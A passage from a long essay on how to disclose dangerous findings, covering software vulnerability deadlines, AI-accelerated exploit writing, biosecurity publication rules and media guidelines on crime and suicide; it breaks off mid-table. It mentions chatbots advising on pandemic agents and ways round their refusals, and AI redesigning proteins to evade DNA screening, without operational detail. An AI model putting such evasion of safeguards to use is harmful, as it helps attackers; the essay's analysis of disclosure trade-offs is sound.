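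The deeper disagreement was about how well customers can judge the threats they face. Sassaman (2003), in *Master Key Copying Revealed (Matt Blaze of ATT Labs)*, reported the prevailing opinion in physical security that they are not the best judges. Schneier (2003), in *Locks and Full Disclosure*, took the opposite view. Some lock designs resisted the attack, but they had stayed rare because customers didn't know they had a reason to ask for them. Yet in 1994 a thief knew enough to make a master key to a series of safe-deposit boxes and stole jewels worth 1.5 million Australian dollars.

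### From full disclosure to deadlines

Programmers had been having the same argument about software flaws. Supporters of full disclosure published every detail of a flaw at once, even if no fix existed, to warn users and embarrass the vendor into acting. Others preferred coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells those who can fix the flaw before the public. In the early form of coordinated disclosure, the vendor decided when the public would be told.

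Google's researchers worked that way for over a decade. According to Google Project Zero (2019), many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, therefore set a 90-day deadline, after which it publishes the flaw whether or not the vendor has fixed it. By July 2025 it had applied the deadline to 2,131 flaws and published only 95 of them without a fix.

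One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years. That is encouraging, but Project Zero has no comparison group of vendors without deadlines, and some vendors would probably have improved anyway. It also acknowledges that some companies fix the bugs it reports before those reported without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for bugs other people reported.

### One flaw, day by day

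Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page lists the team's current reports, including one about Xclipse, a graphics processor made by Samsung's chip division. The team handled that report under its *90+30 policy*.

1. On 3 July 2026 Project Zero sent Samsung a technical description of the flaw, which started the 90 days.
2. Within about a week, Project Zero's rules called for it to announce that the report existed. Such an announcement gives the vendor, the product, the date and the deadline, and nothing about the flaw itself.
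3. On 1 October, day 90, Samsung still had no fix. Project Zero would normally have published the details, but it can allow 14 more days if the vendor expects to finish in that time.
4. On 5 October, day 94, Samsung fixed the flaw.
5. With the extension, the policy sets publication for day 120, which was 31 October. Users therefore had 26 days to install the fix before the details came out.

A vendor that releases a fix sooner gives its users slightly longer to install it before the flaw's details are published. If Samsung had released the fix on day 47, Project Zero would have waited the usual 30 days and published the details on day 77. If attackers had already been using the flaw, Samsung would have had seven days to fix it instead of 90.

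Even a fix released on time may take a while to reach users. Project Zero doesn't know when the first phone received this one, because phone makers have to build the chip maker's correction into their own updates. Willis (2025) announced the early notices as a trial and explained that they should alert phone makers sooner. Google sometimes misses the deadline too. Of the six reports overdue on 3 November 2026, five concerned its own Android software or Pixel phones, and three of those five dated from March.

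The early notice is a bare claim, the lowest level of detail a demonstrator can choose. Willis calls it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", and that seems right for a single entry. The whole list reveals a little more. In early November, 30 of the 44 reports still within their deadline concerned Apple's image-handling software. Someone with an AI tool for finding flaws could use that to decide where to look, though Apple's phones already get plenty of attention.

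Project Zero also publishes its proofs of concept, working examples that show an attack is possible. It argues that attackers study each fix and soon work out what was wrong, while defenders seldom have time to do the same. Defenders can use the code to check that a fix works and to recognise an attack. The code usually covers only one part of a real attack, so a criminal would still have a lot to do.

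### Does disclosure increase attacks?

Project Zero believes that publishing a few unfixed flaws makes no meaningful difference to attackers in the short run, but measurements by others are less reassuring.

Nandkumar, Arora and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, compared attacks on software flaws that were secret, published, or patched by the vendor. They recorded attacks on 14 decoy computers, which had no legitimate visitors who could be mistaken for attackers. Attacks jumped when a vendor patched a secret flaw, then gradually declined. They fell when a vendor patched a published flaw, but later rose slowly. In a simulation of a typical flaw, publication alone raised attacks only from about 5 to 5.2 a day.

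Attackers seem to have learned something from the patch itself. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication if there was a patch, compared with 40 days if there wasn't. These results come from 2002 and 2003, and only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any attacks. The decoys recorded attempts, not losses, and an attempt on a patched computer does no harm.

Bilge and Dumitras (2013) found a much larger increase in a much larger study, *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*. They searched records from 11 million Windows computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, the volume of attacks on these flaws rose by as much as 100,000 times.

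That figure is a maximum, and it depends partly on counting variants of malicious files, some of which were the same attack repackaged. Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging could explain the whole rise, but they had no similar flaws that stayed secret, so they can't say how attacks would have grown without disclosure. Secrecy hadn't protected the early victims either, since attacks had gone on for 312 days on average before the public heard of the flaw, mostly against fewer than 1,000 of the computers. Disclosure exposed many more people to attack, but it also gave them and the vendor a chance to respond.

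Ransbotham and Mitra (2016), in *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, concluded that full disclosure leads to attacks but that the attacks end sooner. A short period of heavy attacks could do more or less damage than a long period of light ones, depending on how quickly people install the fix.

Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, produced with the security company Kenna Security, is the most relevant study for anyone deciding whether to release exploit code (software that makes use of a flaw). It drew on data from nearly 500 organisations. When exploit code became public before a patch, attacks began 98 days earlier on average. Early release didn't make organisations fix the flaw sooner, and it slowed the production of rules for detecting attacks. There was also about 15 times as much attack activity against flaws with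 public code as against flaws without it.

Kenna sold software that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, so it had a commercial interest in showing that public code matters. A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the same flaws attract both researchers who write code and criminals who attack. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) found public proofs of concept for 4% of low-severity flaws and 14% of critical ones.

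An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there are 1,000 severe flaws and 9,000 minor ones. Criminals ignore published code and attack 20% of the severe flaws and 1% of the minor ones. Researchers publish code for 30% of the severe flaws and 5% of the minor ones.

Attacked, with code = (300 × 0.2 + 450 × 0.01) ÷ 750 = 8.6%

Attacked, without code = (700 × 0.2 + 8,550 × 0.01) ÷ 9,250 = 2.4%

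Criminals attack flaws with public code three and a half times as often as flaws without it, although the code has no effect. A difference in severity could therefore explain part of Cyentia's 15-fold gap, but probably not all of it. The attacks could also partly explain the 98 days, since code sometimes becomes public after defenders catch criminals using it.

Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* reports from the same study that most flaws with public code showed no sign of attack, and that about two-thirds of observed exploitations had no known public code. Many of those exploitations needed no code at all. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) likewise calls public code and real attacks only loosely linked. The paper examines Project Glasswing, a programme in which Anthropic gave selected organisations an advanced model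 for defensive work.

Researchers who count published exploits as attacks get badly inflated results. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes a dataset that at first recorded each published exploit as an attack. After the dataset's compilers corrected this, the number of flaws listed as "exploited before disclosure" fell from 458 to 86.

Public exploit code could help defenders more than Cyentia found. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) presents a method for turning proof-of-concept code into rules for detecting signs of attack in a company's records. For 33 of the flaws it studied, public code had appeared a median of 22 days before the first published detection rule. Defenders could have used that time to make rules from the code, although attackers had access to it too.

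Releasing working code before a patch probably helps attackers on balance, though nobody has measured well by how much. This is consistent with Project Zero's success, because its deadlines work mainly through the threat of publication, and it has seldom had to publish without a fix.

### How AI strains the deadlines

A 90-day disclosure deadline makes sense if few other people are likely to find the flaw in that time and if attackers need a while to learn from the patch. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, argues that neither is still true. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes the cases behind his argument.

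In April 2026 Anand reported a serious flaw in an online shop and learned that ten other people had reported it in the previous six weeks. In a separate test, Anand used a language model to turn newly released patches for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working exploit in half an hour. This used to take experienced specialists days.

Hyunwoo Kim found a flaw in Linux and agreed with the groups that distribute the operating system to keep the flaw secret for five days while they prepared patches. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same type of flaw published it. None of the distributors had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

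Anand chose these cases to make a point, so they don't show how often such things happen. But opportunities to learn from patches are common. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 flaws whose fixes were public on GitHub. For 97.1% of them, the earliest version of the fix predated the flaw's official announcement, by a median of 18 days. Anyone watching could have studied the fix during that time. Doing so used to be worth an expert's time only for valuable targets, but AI has reduced the effort enough to make it worth trying on ordinary ones.

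Anand wants researchers to set shorter deadlines and vendors to fix critical flaws immediately. A large company can assign more engineers to a fix, but much of the world's software depends on small open-source projects whose maintainers may be volunteers, and a shorter deadline doesn't give these projects more people to do the work. Melissa Hathaway calls instead for large-scale coordination of patches and investment in automated repair, according to the abstract of her article reproduced in Schneier (2026), *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*.

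Anthropic's published figures show how far fixing software flaws has fallen behind finding them. The company uses Claude Mythos Preview and its other models to look for flaws in open-source software. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or 12%.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
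| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The 5,087 reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent without outside review, so some may be false alarms. Some reports were only days old, and maintainers may have fixed flaws without Anthropic knowing. But 12% is still far below the 95% that Project Zero achieves with mostly larger vendors and far fewer reports.

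A shortage of people slows both the reporting and the fixing of flaws. Anthropic says that human review limits how quickly it can report flaws, and that it has confirmed some it hasn't yet had the capacity to report. A criminal with a similar model doesn't have to write a careful report or wait for a volunteer maintainer to respond. Longer disclosure deadlines would give maintainers more time to fix flaws, but would also give criminals more time to find the same ones.

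### Proving a finding without revealing it

When a company says it has found thousands of secret flaws, outsiders largely have to trust it. Anthropic partly addresses this problem with hash commitments. A hash function turns any document into a short string of characters that identifies it. Changing one letter of the document produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly recover the document from the string or write another document that produces the same one.

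Anthropic writes down the details of a flaw, computes a hash of them, and publishes the hash in a public ledger with a date, while keeping the details private. After telling the maintainer, it adds the discovery date, the status and any severity ratings. When the disclosure period ends, it reveals the project and the type of flaw and publishes the details. Anyone can then hash those details and compare the result with the published hash. If they match, Anthropic had the same text when it published the hash.

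If a finder publishes the hash of a short, predictable text, an outsider could guess at the text, hash each guess and look for a match. The finder can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before hashing it, but must reveal the string later so that others can check the hash.

The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Until Anthropic reveals an entry, outsiders can't tell whether it describes a dangerous flaw, a trivial one or a mistake. They also can't check the severity ratings or see whether two entries describe nearly the same thing. The commitment date comes from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash. Outsiders can be sure only of the day someone first saw the hash in public.

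A dishonest finder could also commit to many guesses and later reveal only the good ones. Anthropic's ledger makes this harder, because withdrawn entries stay visible and are marked as withdrawn. Anthropic's critics still have to wait to judge most of its claimed findings, and meanwhile the company can enjoy the publicity.

### What carries over to AI misuse

Coordinated disclosure works best for AI when a chatbot does something its maker has tried to prevent. The demonstrator can send the conversation to the company, as Reuters did when Gemini wrote a phishing email, and publish after a fix or a deadline. But retraining a model is less precise than correcting a line of code. The retrained model may refuse the reported request and still comply with a slightly different one, so neither the company nor the demonstrator can easily tell whether the problem is fixed.

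The same request may also work on several companies' models. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a shared system for passing reports to every developer affected. The shared system would spare researchers from finding the right contact at each company, but it would also reveal unfixed flaws to many more people, which worries some security researchers. Google Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports beyond the vendor, because it has seen wider embargoes lead to leaks and slower patches. A shared system could reduce that risk by sending the full method only to developers whose models had failed a test.

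Researchers also disagree about releasing code. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) found that 36% of the papers it sampled on the security of language AI had no usable public code. It describes this as a failing by the standards of computer security, because defenders have to rebuild each attack before they can study it. Publishing attack code makes sense in software partly because patches eventually make most of it harmless. If an AI company has no reliable fix, the code may stay useful to attackers for much longer, which strengthens the case for giving it only to defenders.

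Voice cloning fits security's disclosure model least well. A demonstrator could give one seller 90 days to add a better consent check, but other sellers' products and the free software would stay the same, and no update can stop people from trusting what sounds like a relative's voice.

Blaze's work on master keys is a closer precedent than most software disclosures. He had no patch to offer either, and building owners had to protect themselves by replacing their locks or giving up master keys. He therefore wrote a fact sheet explaining which buildings were at risk and what owners could do. He described the attack procedure in a separate technical paper, which he also made public. Anna's employer could publish an equivalent of the fact sheet without an equivalent of the paper.

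Leaving the method out permanently is easier to justify for voice fraud than for software. Project Zero publishes details 30 days after a patch because by then many users have installed it. Voice fraud has no equivalent patch, so the exact script of the call could help a fraudster next year as much as today. The organisation could still publish a hash of the full record when it releases the film, and let a regulator or an independent expert examine the record privately. The hash would show that nobody had altered the record since, though it wouldn't prove that the call was genuine.

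## How does biosecurity decide what to publish?

Biosecurity is the effort to prevent the misuse of dangerous organisms and toxins. People who work in it are more cautious about disclosure than software researchers, because a published paper about a dangerous virus can't be recalled and could help an attacker for years before defenders caught up. People can't install a patch against a new virus, just as families can't install one against calls from cloned voices. The first Covid vaccines took most of a year to develop, which was a record, and then had to reach billions of people.

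The possible harm is also far greater. Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, put the deaths from Covid at 20 million or more. If publishing a method raised the chance of another such pandemic by one in a million, the expected death toll would be 20. Nobody could detect such a small change in risk. Security researchers can count attacks before and after they publish, but biologists have no such record.

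One laboratory's mistake can also undo every other laboratory's caution. If ten laboratories hold the same dangerous result, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will make that mistake.

Chance that at least one publishes = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. A laboratory that wants to publish findings that others have withheld should first ask them why they withheld them.

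Lewis and colleagues advise biologists to look for hazards before doing the work, compare how much the results would help good and bad actors, and release the results in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones.

### Can people learn it from a paper?

Some scholars of weapons programmes think biologists worry too much about published papers. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) argues that laboratory work depends on tacit skill, which people learn through practice and from colleagues and can't easily write down. Even state programmes with money and trained scientists struggled for years. Al-Zawahiri attributed al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons to its enemies' warnings about them, but the group never produced one.

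Some of the failures that people attribute to missing skill may have come from missing knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) mentions the hypothesis that the lead scientist of the Aum Shinrikyo cult, a trained virologist, failed to appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it makes. If so, he lacked a fact that he could have found in a textbook. Unlike a search engine, a chatbot might have corrected him without his asking.

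The control group in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* provides the best test of the argument. In that trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher. The 76 people in the control group could use only the internet for help, and five of them completed the core tasks.

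A lack of tacit skill therefore stopped most of them, but not all. A real misuser would also need to find a laboratory, obtain dangerous material and keep the work secret, but might have more than eight weeks. The argument is a good reason to expect little harm from most papers, but a weaker one for a paper that thousands of people with laboratory training could use.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus University in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The teams wanted to know whether it could cause a pandemic. Fouchier submitted his paper to Science, and Kawaoka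 sent his to Nature.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies, and the government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the data that would let others repeat the experiments. NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* calls this recommendation unprecedented. Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the board feared a bioterror attack. It also worried about accidents, since other laboratories might take up the work after reading the papers, and one of them could let a virus escape.

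Some people needed the parts that redaction would remove. Health officials in countries with infected poultry, for example, could have used them to look for the same changes in local viruses. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that both journals agreed in principle to redact the papers if the US government set up a way to give the full versions to researchers and officials who needed them. Experts who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 concluded that such a system was impractical and recommended full publication.

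American export controls were a further obstacle. They apply once someone withholds scientific information for security reasons, and CTV News reported that they would have made it impossible to share the redacted data. The board had recommended something between public release and restriction, which the law did not provide for.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It now judged that the data would not immediately enable misuse and might improve surveillance of wild viruses. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision. The papers appeared in May and June.

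New evidence explains only part of the reversal. According to CTV News, one member said afterwards that the board would have preferred to keep the redactions. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reports that in April the board was still asking the government to develop a system of controlled access. Michael Osterholm, a member who dissented, complained that the board had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript".

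Redaction might not have protected much by then, because Fouchier had described his findings at a conference in September 2011 and other flu specialists knew roughly what he had done. Flu researchers voluntarily paused this kind of work in January 2012 and resumed it a year later, but the board had to decide about experiments that were already finished.

Nobody is known to have misused the papers, but they have become easier to find. When three groups of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked chatbots about possible pandemics in 2023, the chatbots directed all of them to the H5N1 viruses reported in 2012. The board could hardly have foreseen that. Soice and colleagues, who describe the exercise, doubt that these viruses would spread well among people.

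Lewis and colleagues discuss a case in which temporary secrecy worked better. In 2013, scientists in California reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence. Other laboratories later found that an existing antitoxin did work, and the sequence became public. The scientists had tied their secrecy to the lack of an effective antitoxin, so everyone knew that finding one would end it.

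### Rules on dual-use research

The US government issued its first policy on dual-use research (well-intended research whose results could also cause harm) on 29 March 2012, the day before the board announced its reversal. It added duties for research institutions in 2014 and guidance on potential pandemic pathogens in 2017. A single policy was to replace all of these on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order calling for a new policy within 120 days. The order also suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes an organism or toxin more harmful.

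The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026, about ten months late. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, whereas earlier policies mostly required extra oversight. It also replaces the old lists of covered organisms with a general assessment of risk.

Most of the decisions now come before an experiment begins:

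1. A scientist who applies for federal money must state in writing whether the proposed work is, or could become, dangerous gain-of-function research. Information that others could misuse counts among the possible harms.
2. If it might, the scientist and a committee at their institution weigh the risks and benefits.
3. If an agency is considering the project for funding, they also write a plan for reducing the risks, which can cover cybersecurity, what the team will share, and notice to journals before it submits a manuscript.
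4. A single independent body reviews the plan and should normally make its recommendation within 90 days.
5. If the work takes a dangerous turn after it starts, the scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours.

The policy is much less demanding for publishers. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for such manuscripts, and editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual. The policy also doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even when someone uses AI to design new forms of biological agents, unless a country or organisation on the government's list of concern is involved. With that exception, an AI demonstration that involves no lab work would fall outside the ban.

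Scientists disagree about where the policy will lead. In ASM (2026), an American society of microbiologists argues that if the policy's broad categories shut research down, it will be harder to respond to outbreaks. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long wanted stricter controls, but he says officials could implement the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to a news report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

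That depends largely on guidance that agencies were still writing in November. One passage of the policy gives them 120 days, until 17 November 2026, and another gives them 180. NIH said in a July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that projects it had flagged would stay paused until it issued its own requirements. They were still paused in mid-November, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes. American scientists were therefore subject to a ban and a pause but did not yet have a working procedure for borderline cases.

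### Three warnings, three choices

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes a demonstration close to the kind that worries biosecurity specialists, though in chemistry. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the researchers' company, which uses AI to look for new medicines, to a conference on the misuse of science. To prepare, the researchers used their model to generate toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In less than six hours it generated 40,000, including a known nerve agent. The researchers withheld the details from the paper, including the list of molecules.

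Nobody made any of the new molecules, so their toxicity is only a prediction. Anyone with the skill and materials to make a nerve agent could make a known one instead. The article therefore probably gave little help to misusers, even though it revealed the idea. It was meant for other drug designers, many of whom had never considered misuse, and they didn't need the list of molecules to start thinking about it.

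Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) published a warning about mirror bacteria when they thought the technology to create them was at least ten years away. These bacteria would consist of mirror images of the molecules that make up all known life. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and they could then infect people, animals and plants. *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* and an accompanying technical report of about 300 pages argue that nobody should create them. Some of the researchers who issued the warning had been working towards mirror cells.

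The warning about mirror bacteria had to be public because scientists and funders might have taken the first steps toward creating them for good reasons, and only an open argument could persuade them to stop. Under the July 2026 policy, creating mirror organisms now counts as dangerous gain-of-function research, so the warning seems to have reached the government while the work was still easy to stop. But the report will still be available if mirror bacteria become feasible, and a future misuser could learn from it why they would be so dangerous. Warning people early makes sense only if it reduces the chance that anyone develops the technology by more than it increases the temptation to use it.

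Microsoft's researchers chose to fix a weakness in DNA screening software before publishing their findings. Many companies that make DNA to order use this software to check whether a customer has requested something dangerous. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that the software often missed them. They made none of the proteins, so they couldn't confirm that the redesigned versions would still work.

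The researchers told the makers of the screening software what they had found in confidence, helped to improve the software, and published only in October 2025, about two years after they had started. The improved software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work, but it doesn't help when a DNA company doesn't screen its orders. NIH will require the researchers it funds to buy from suppliers that follow a national screening policy by July 2027, according to Harvard Medical School, but the requirement won't cover other customers.

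Other scientists need the study's data and code to check it, but these could also help someone evade screening. Microsoft therefore gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is. Applicants state who they are, where they work and how they plan to use the material. Biosecurity experts review each request, and successful applicants must sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality before they receive anything.

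The arrangement also includes money for running costs, rules for releasing material once the danger has passed, and a plan for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Science, which had received one of the bird flu papers in 2011, agreed to publish on these terms. The bird flu advisers had wanted roughly this kind of controlled access but had no organisation to run it. The Microsoft researchers had years to prepare, while the government tried to design a system in a few months with two finished manuscripts waiting.

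Vetting has drawbacks too. A reviewer can turn away an honest applicant from an unfamiliar institution or approve a dishonest one with good credentials. A signed agreement deters people who have a career to lose, but it can't undo a leak.

### Did the chatbot demonstrations overstate the danger?

A 2023 exercise at MIT became one of the best-known warnings about chatbots and biology. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses, pointed to published laboratory methods and suggested ways to obtain materials. Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic agents "widely accessible" as soon as scientists credibly identified them.

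No comparison group tried the same task with only a search engine, so the exercise can't show how much the chatbots added. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices. Soice and colleagues acknowledge that it was a qualitative classroom exercise without detailed records, and that chatbots could not yet guide a beginner through the whole process, but they write much more confidently in their abstract.

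They published because they thought the viruses were unlikely to cause a pandemic even if someone released them. That is a fair defence of naming the viruses, but not of including information about obtaining materials and getting past chatbots' refusals, which would be just as useful to someone with a more dangerous virus. A shorter public version could have reported that the chatbots gave such advice without repeating it.

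Controlled trials suggested that the chatbots of that period added little. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had small teams plan an attack on paper, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. Patwardhan and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI, in *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation*, asked 50 biologists and 50 students questions about the steps involved. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review from the end of 2024, judged much of the research speculative or methodologically weak and found no immediate risk from the models then available. Two larger trials followed in 2026.

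| Trial | Task | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mouton, Lucas and Guest | Plan an attack on paper | No significant difference |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Answer written questions | Slightly higher scores, but not significantly |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Solve biology problems on a computer | About four times as accurate |
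| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* | Do laboratory work | 5.2% finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% |

The tasks differ too much for the table to show a trend, but the gap between the two 2026 trials fits the argument about tacit skill quite well. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most useful source, and the chatbot users came to think less of the chatbots over the weeks. The chatbots gave clear instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes on a harder task.

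When the researchers pooled all the tasks in the laboratory trial, however, they estimated that a novice with AI was 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without it, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The models ran without some of their usual safeguards, so an ordinary customer might have got less help from them. Neither trial tested the much stronger models of late 2026.

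The MIT exercise therefore probably overstated what the chatbots of 2023 added, mainly because it credited them with everything in their answers. Its prediction that they would become more useful to beginners has held up better. A demonstrator could avoid this overstatement by giving a second group only internet access, which would be very easy to add to a classroom exercise. None of these studies tested whether its own publication helped anyone.

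### What other demonstrators can borrow

A reviewer has more options before a project starts than after it is finished. An outsider who reviewed the consumer organisation's plan before the call to Anna's father could ask whether the caller needs a persuasive new script. If an old, well-known story would make the point just as well, the organisation never has to decide whether to redact a new script. The reviewer could also settle who will see the recording, and stop the project if the answer is unsatisfactory.

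Early review can't catch results that nobody expects. Lewis and colleagues describe Australian scientists who were trying to make mice infertile to control pests, and accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice. The rule that scientists must stop and report is meant for such surprises, and a journalist or campaigner could adopt a similar rule without any government policy.

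Tiered access is harder for AI researchers to adopt, because somebody has to run it. The Grover team gave its larger models to researchers who asked by email, and Heiding and colleagues offered to help others replicate their phishing study. Both teams had to judge strangers' requests themselves while doing their own research, and neither arrangement was likely to last once the team lost interest. An independent institution can apply the same rules to everyone and keep applying them after the researchers have changed jobs.

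Voice fraud has no equivalent of IBBIS. A regulator or a fraud-prevention body that banks already trust could take on the work, but it would need staff to check applicants and years of funding. It would also have to admit many more people, since thousands of bank employees and police officers have a legitimate interest in how the frauds work, and any of them could leak the material. That expense is easier to justify for a dataset that could help someone evade DNA screening than for a telephone script, which the organisation could delete.

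## How do journalists decide what to report?

Scientists who want the restricted data from Microsoft's DNA screening study have to give a name and sign an agreement, but a newspaper can't ask that of its readers. Fraudsters and pensioners get the same story at the same time, and nobody checks why they want it. The public still has a strong claim to hear about a danger, especially one that threatens the readers themselves. But an editor who puts a new fraud on the front page also creates interest in it by telling all readers, including dishonest ones, that it matters.

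Journalists can't choose their audience, so their rules deal with how much detail to give and how prominently to present it. The most developed rules concern crime and suicide.

### Essential details

British broadcasters must follow a code written by Ofcom, the country's media regulator. The code's section on crime, *Section three* (2024), prohibits descriptions or demonstrations of criminal techniques that contain "essential details which could enable the commission of crime", unless they are "editorially justified". Crime means any offence punishable by imprisonment or a fine, which includes fraud. The section also covers the BBC's on-demand services.

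A broadcaster who wanted to show the film of Anna's father would first check whether it contains any detail a viewer would need to commit the fraud. If it does, the broadcaster needs a good reason to include that detail. Otherwise, the rule doesn't apply, however alarming the film is.

Ofcom's first draft was much stricter and would have banned any material that enables viewers or listeners to commit crime. In the responses Ofcom published, Capital Radio objected that the principle behind the draft could cover someone who mentioned on air that they were going on holiday, since burglars would learn that the house was empty. The BBC said that exposing a security loophole may be in the public interest. One member of the public argued that broadcasters have a duty to teach people about criminal techniques so that they can protect themselves. Ofcom accepted that the draft was too broad. It limited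 the rule to essential details and added the exception for editorial justification, giving programmes about security failings and home security as examples.

ITV and the BBC had also suggested limiting the detail that even a justified programme could include. ITV wanted no more than the public interest warranted, and the BBC wanted broadcasters to avoid revealing too much or showing how to make the crime more effective. Ofcom adopted neither limit, so a broadcaster could read the rule as allowing any detail once the programme as a whole is justified. The BBC's wording was better because it would have let Vice expose the weak voice check at Lloyds Bank but not print the adjustments that got past it.

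Channel 4's advice to programme-makers, *Filming with criminals*, partly fills this gap. It says that even a programme about a particular crime won't normally need to show every step, unless viewers have to see all the elements to understand the crime and guard against it. The advice covers common offences, including computer-related crime, and little-known ones such as ingenious frauds. In the film about Anna's father, the exception would justify letting viewers hear the caller's story, because they may need to recognise it, but not showing them the software settings.

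New Zealand's Broadcasting Standards Authority (BSA) has considered whether the crime technique a broadcast explains is novel. BSA's *Law and Order Practice Note*, which summarises its decisions from 1990 to 2005, includes a 1993 ruling against explaining "unusual techniques or an unusual application of a familiar technique of crime". Explaining how scammers use a cloned voice to fake a family emergency would have failed that test in 2019 but might pass it now. If a method is no longer novel, criminals probably know it already, but the audience may not. Some American thieves had known how to steal Kias and Hyundais for about two years before the videos spread. A broadcaster who relied on novelty alone might have shown the method, but Ofcom's rule would still have applied.

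Ofcom's rule has rarely been tested. Ofcom's *Guidance Notes* (2016) records only four breaches of the whole section on crime by May 2016, all for incitement. Either broadcasters had been careful about criminal techniques or few people had complained. The rule doesn't bind newspapers, so Reuters and Vice were free to set their own limits.

### What happens after reports of suicide

Editors have little data on whether people learn crime from news reports, but researchers have studied the effects of reporting suicide for half a century. *When severe violence becomes a script*, a 2026 paper on imitation and violence, calls the imitation of suicide the best-established imitation effect.

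The World Health Organization (WHO) bases its advice to journalists on this research. WHO's *Preventing suicide* (2023) asks them not to describe the method or the place, and not to lead with the story or repeat it unnecessarily. It also asks them to keep the word "suicide" out of most headlines, avoid language that makes suicide seem normal or like a solution, and not link to related material on social media. If editors decide they must mention the method, WHO advises doing so once, in general terms, in the middle of the story. WHO also wants every report to say where people can find help, and encourages stories about people who came through a crisis.

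Some of this advice applies directly to arguments about AI. WHO urges extra caution when a suicide method is unusual, because the novelty that makes it newsworthy may lead others to try it. It also rejects the argument that material is fine to publish because it is already public. A newspaper that prints a suicide note already available online reaches people who would never have seen it there.

*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) is the best summary of the evidence. It combines studies that compared the number of deaths before and after news reports, usually over about a month for celebrity cases.

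| News reports | What researchers counted | Average change | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
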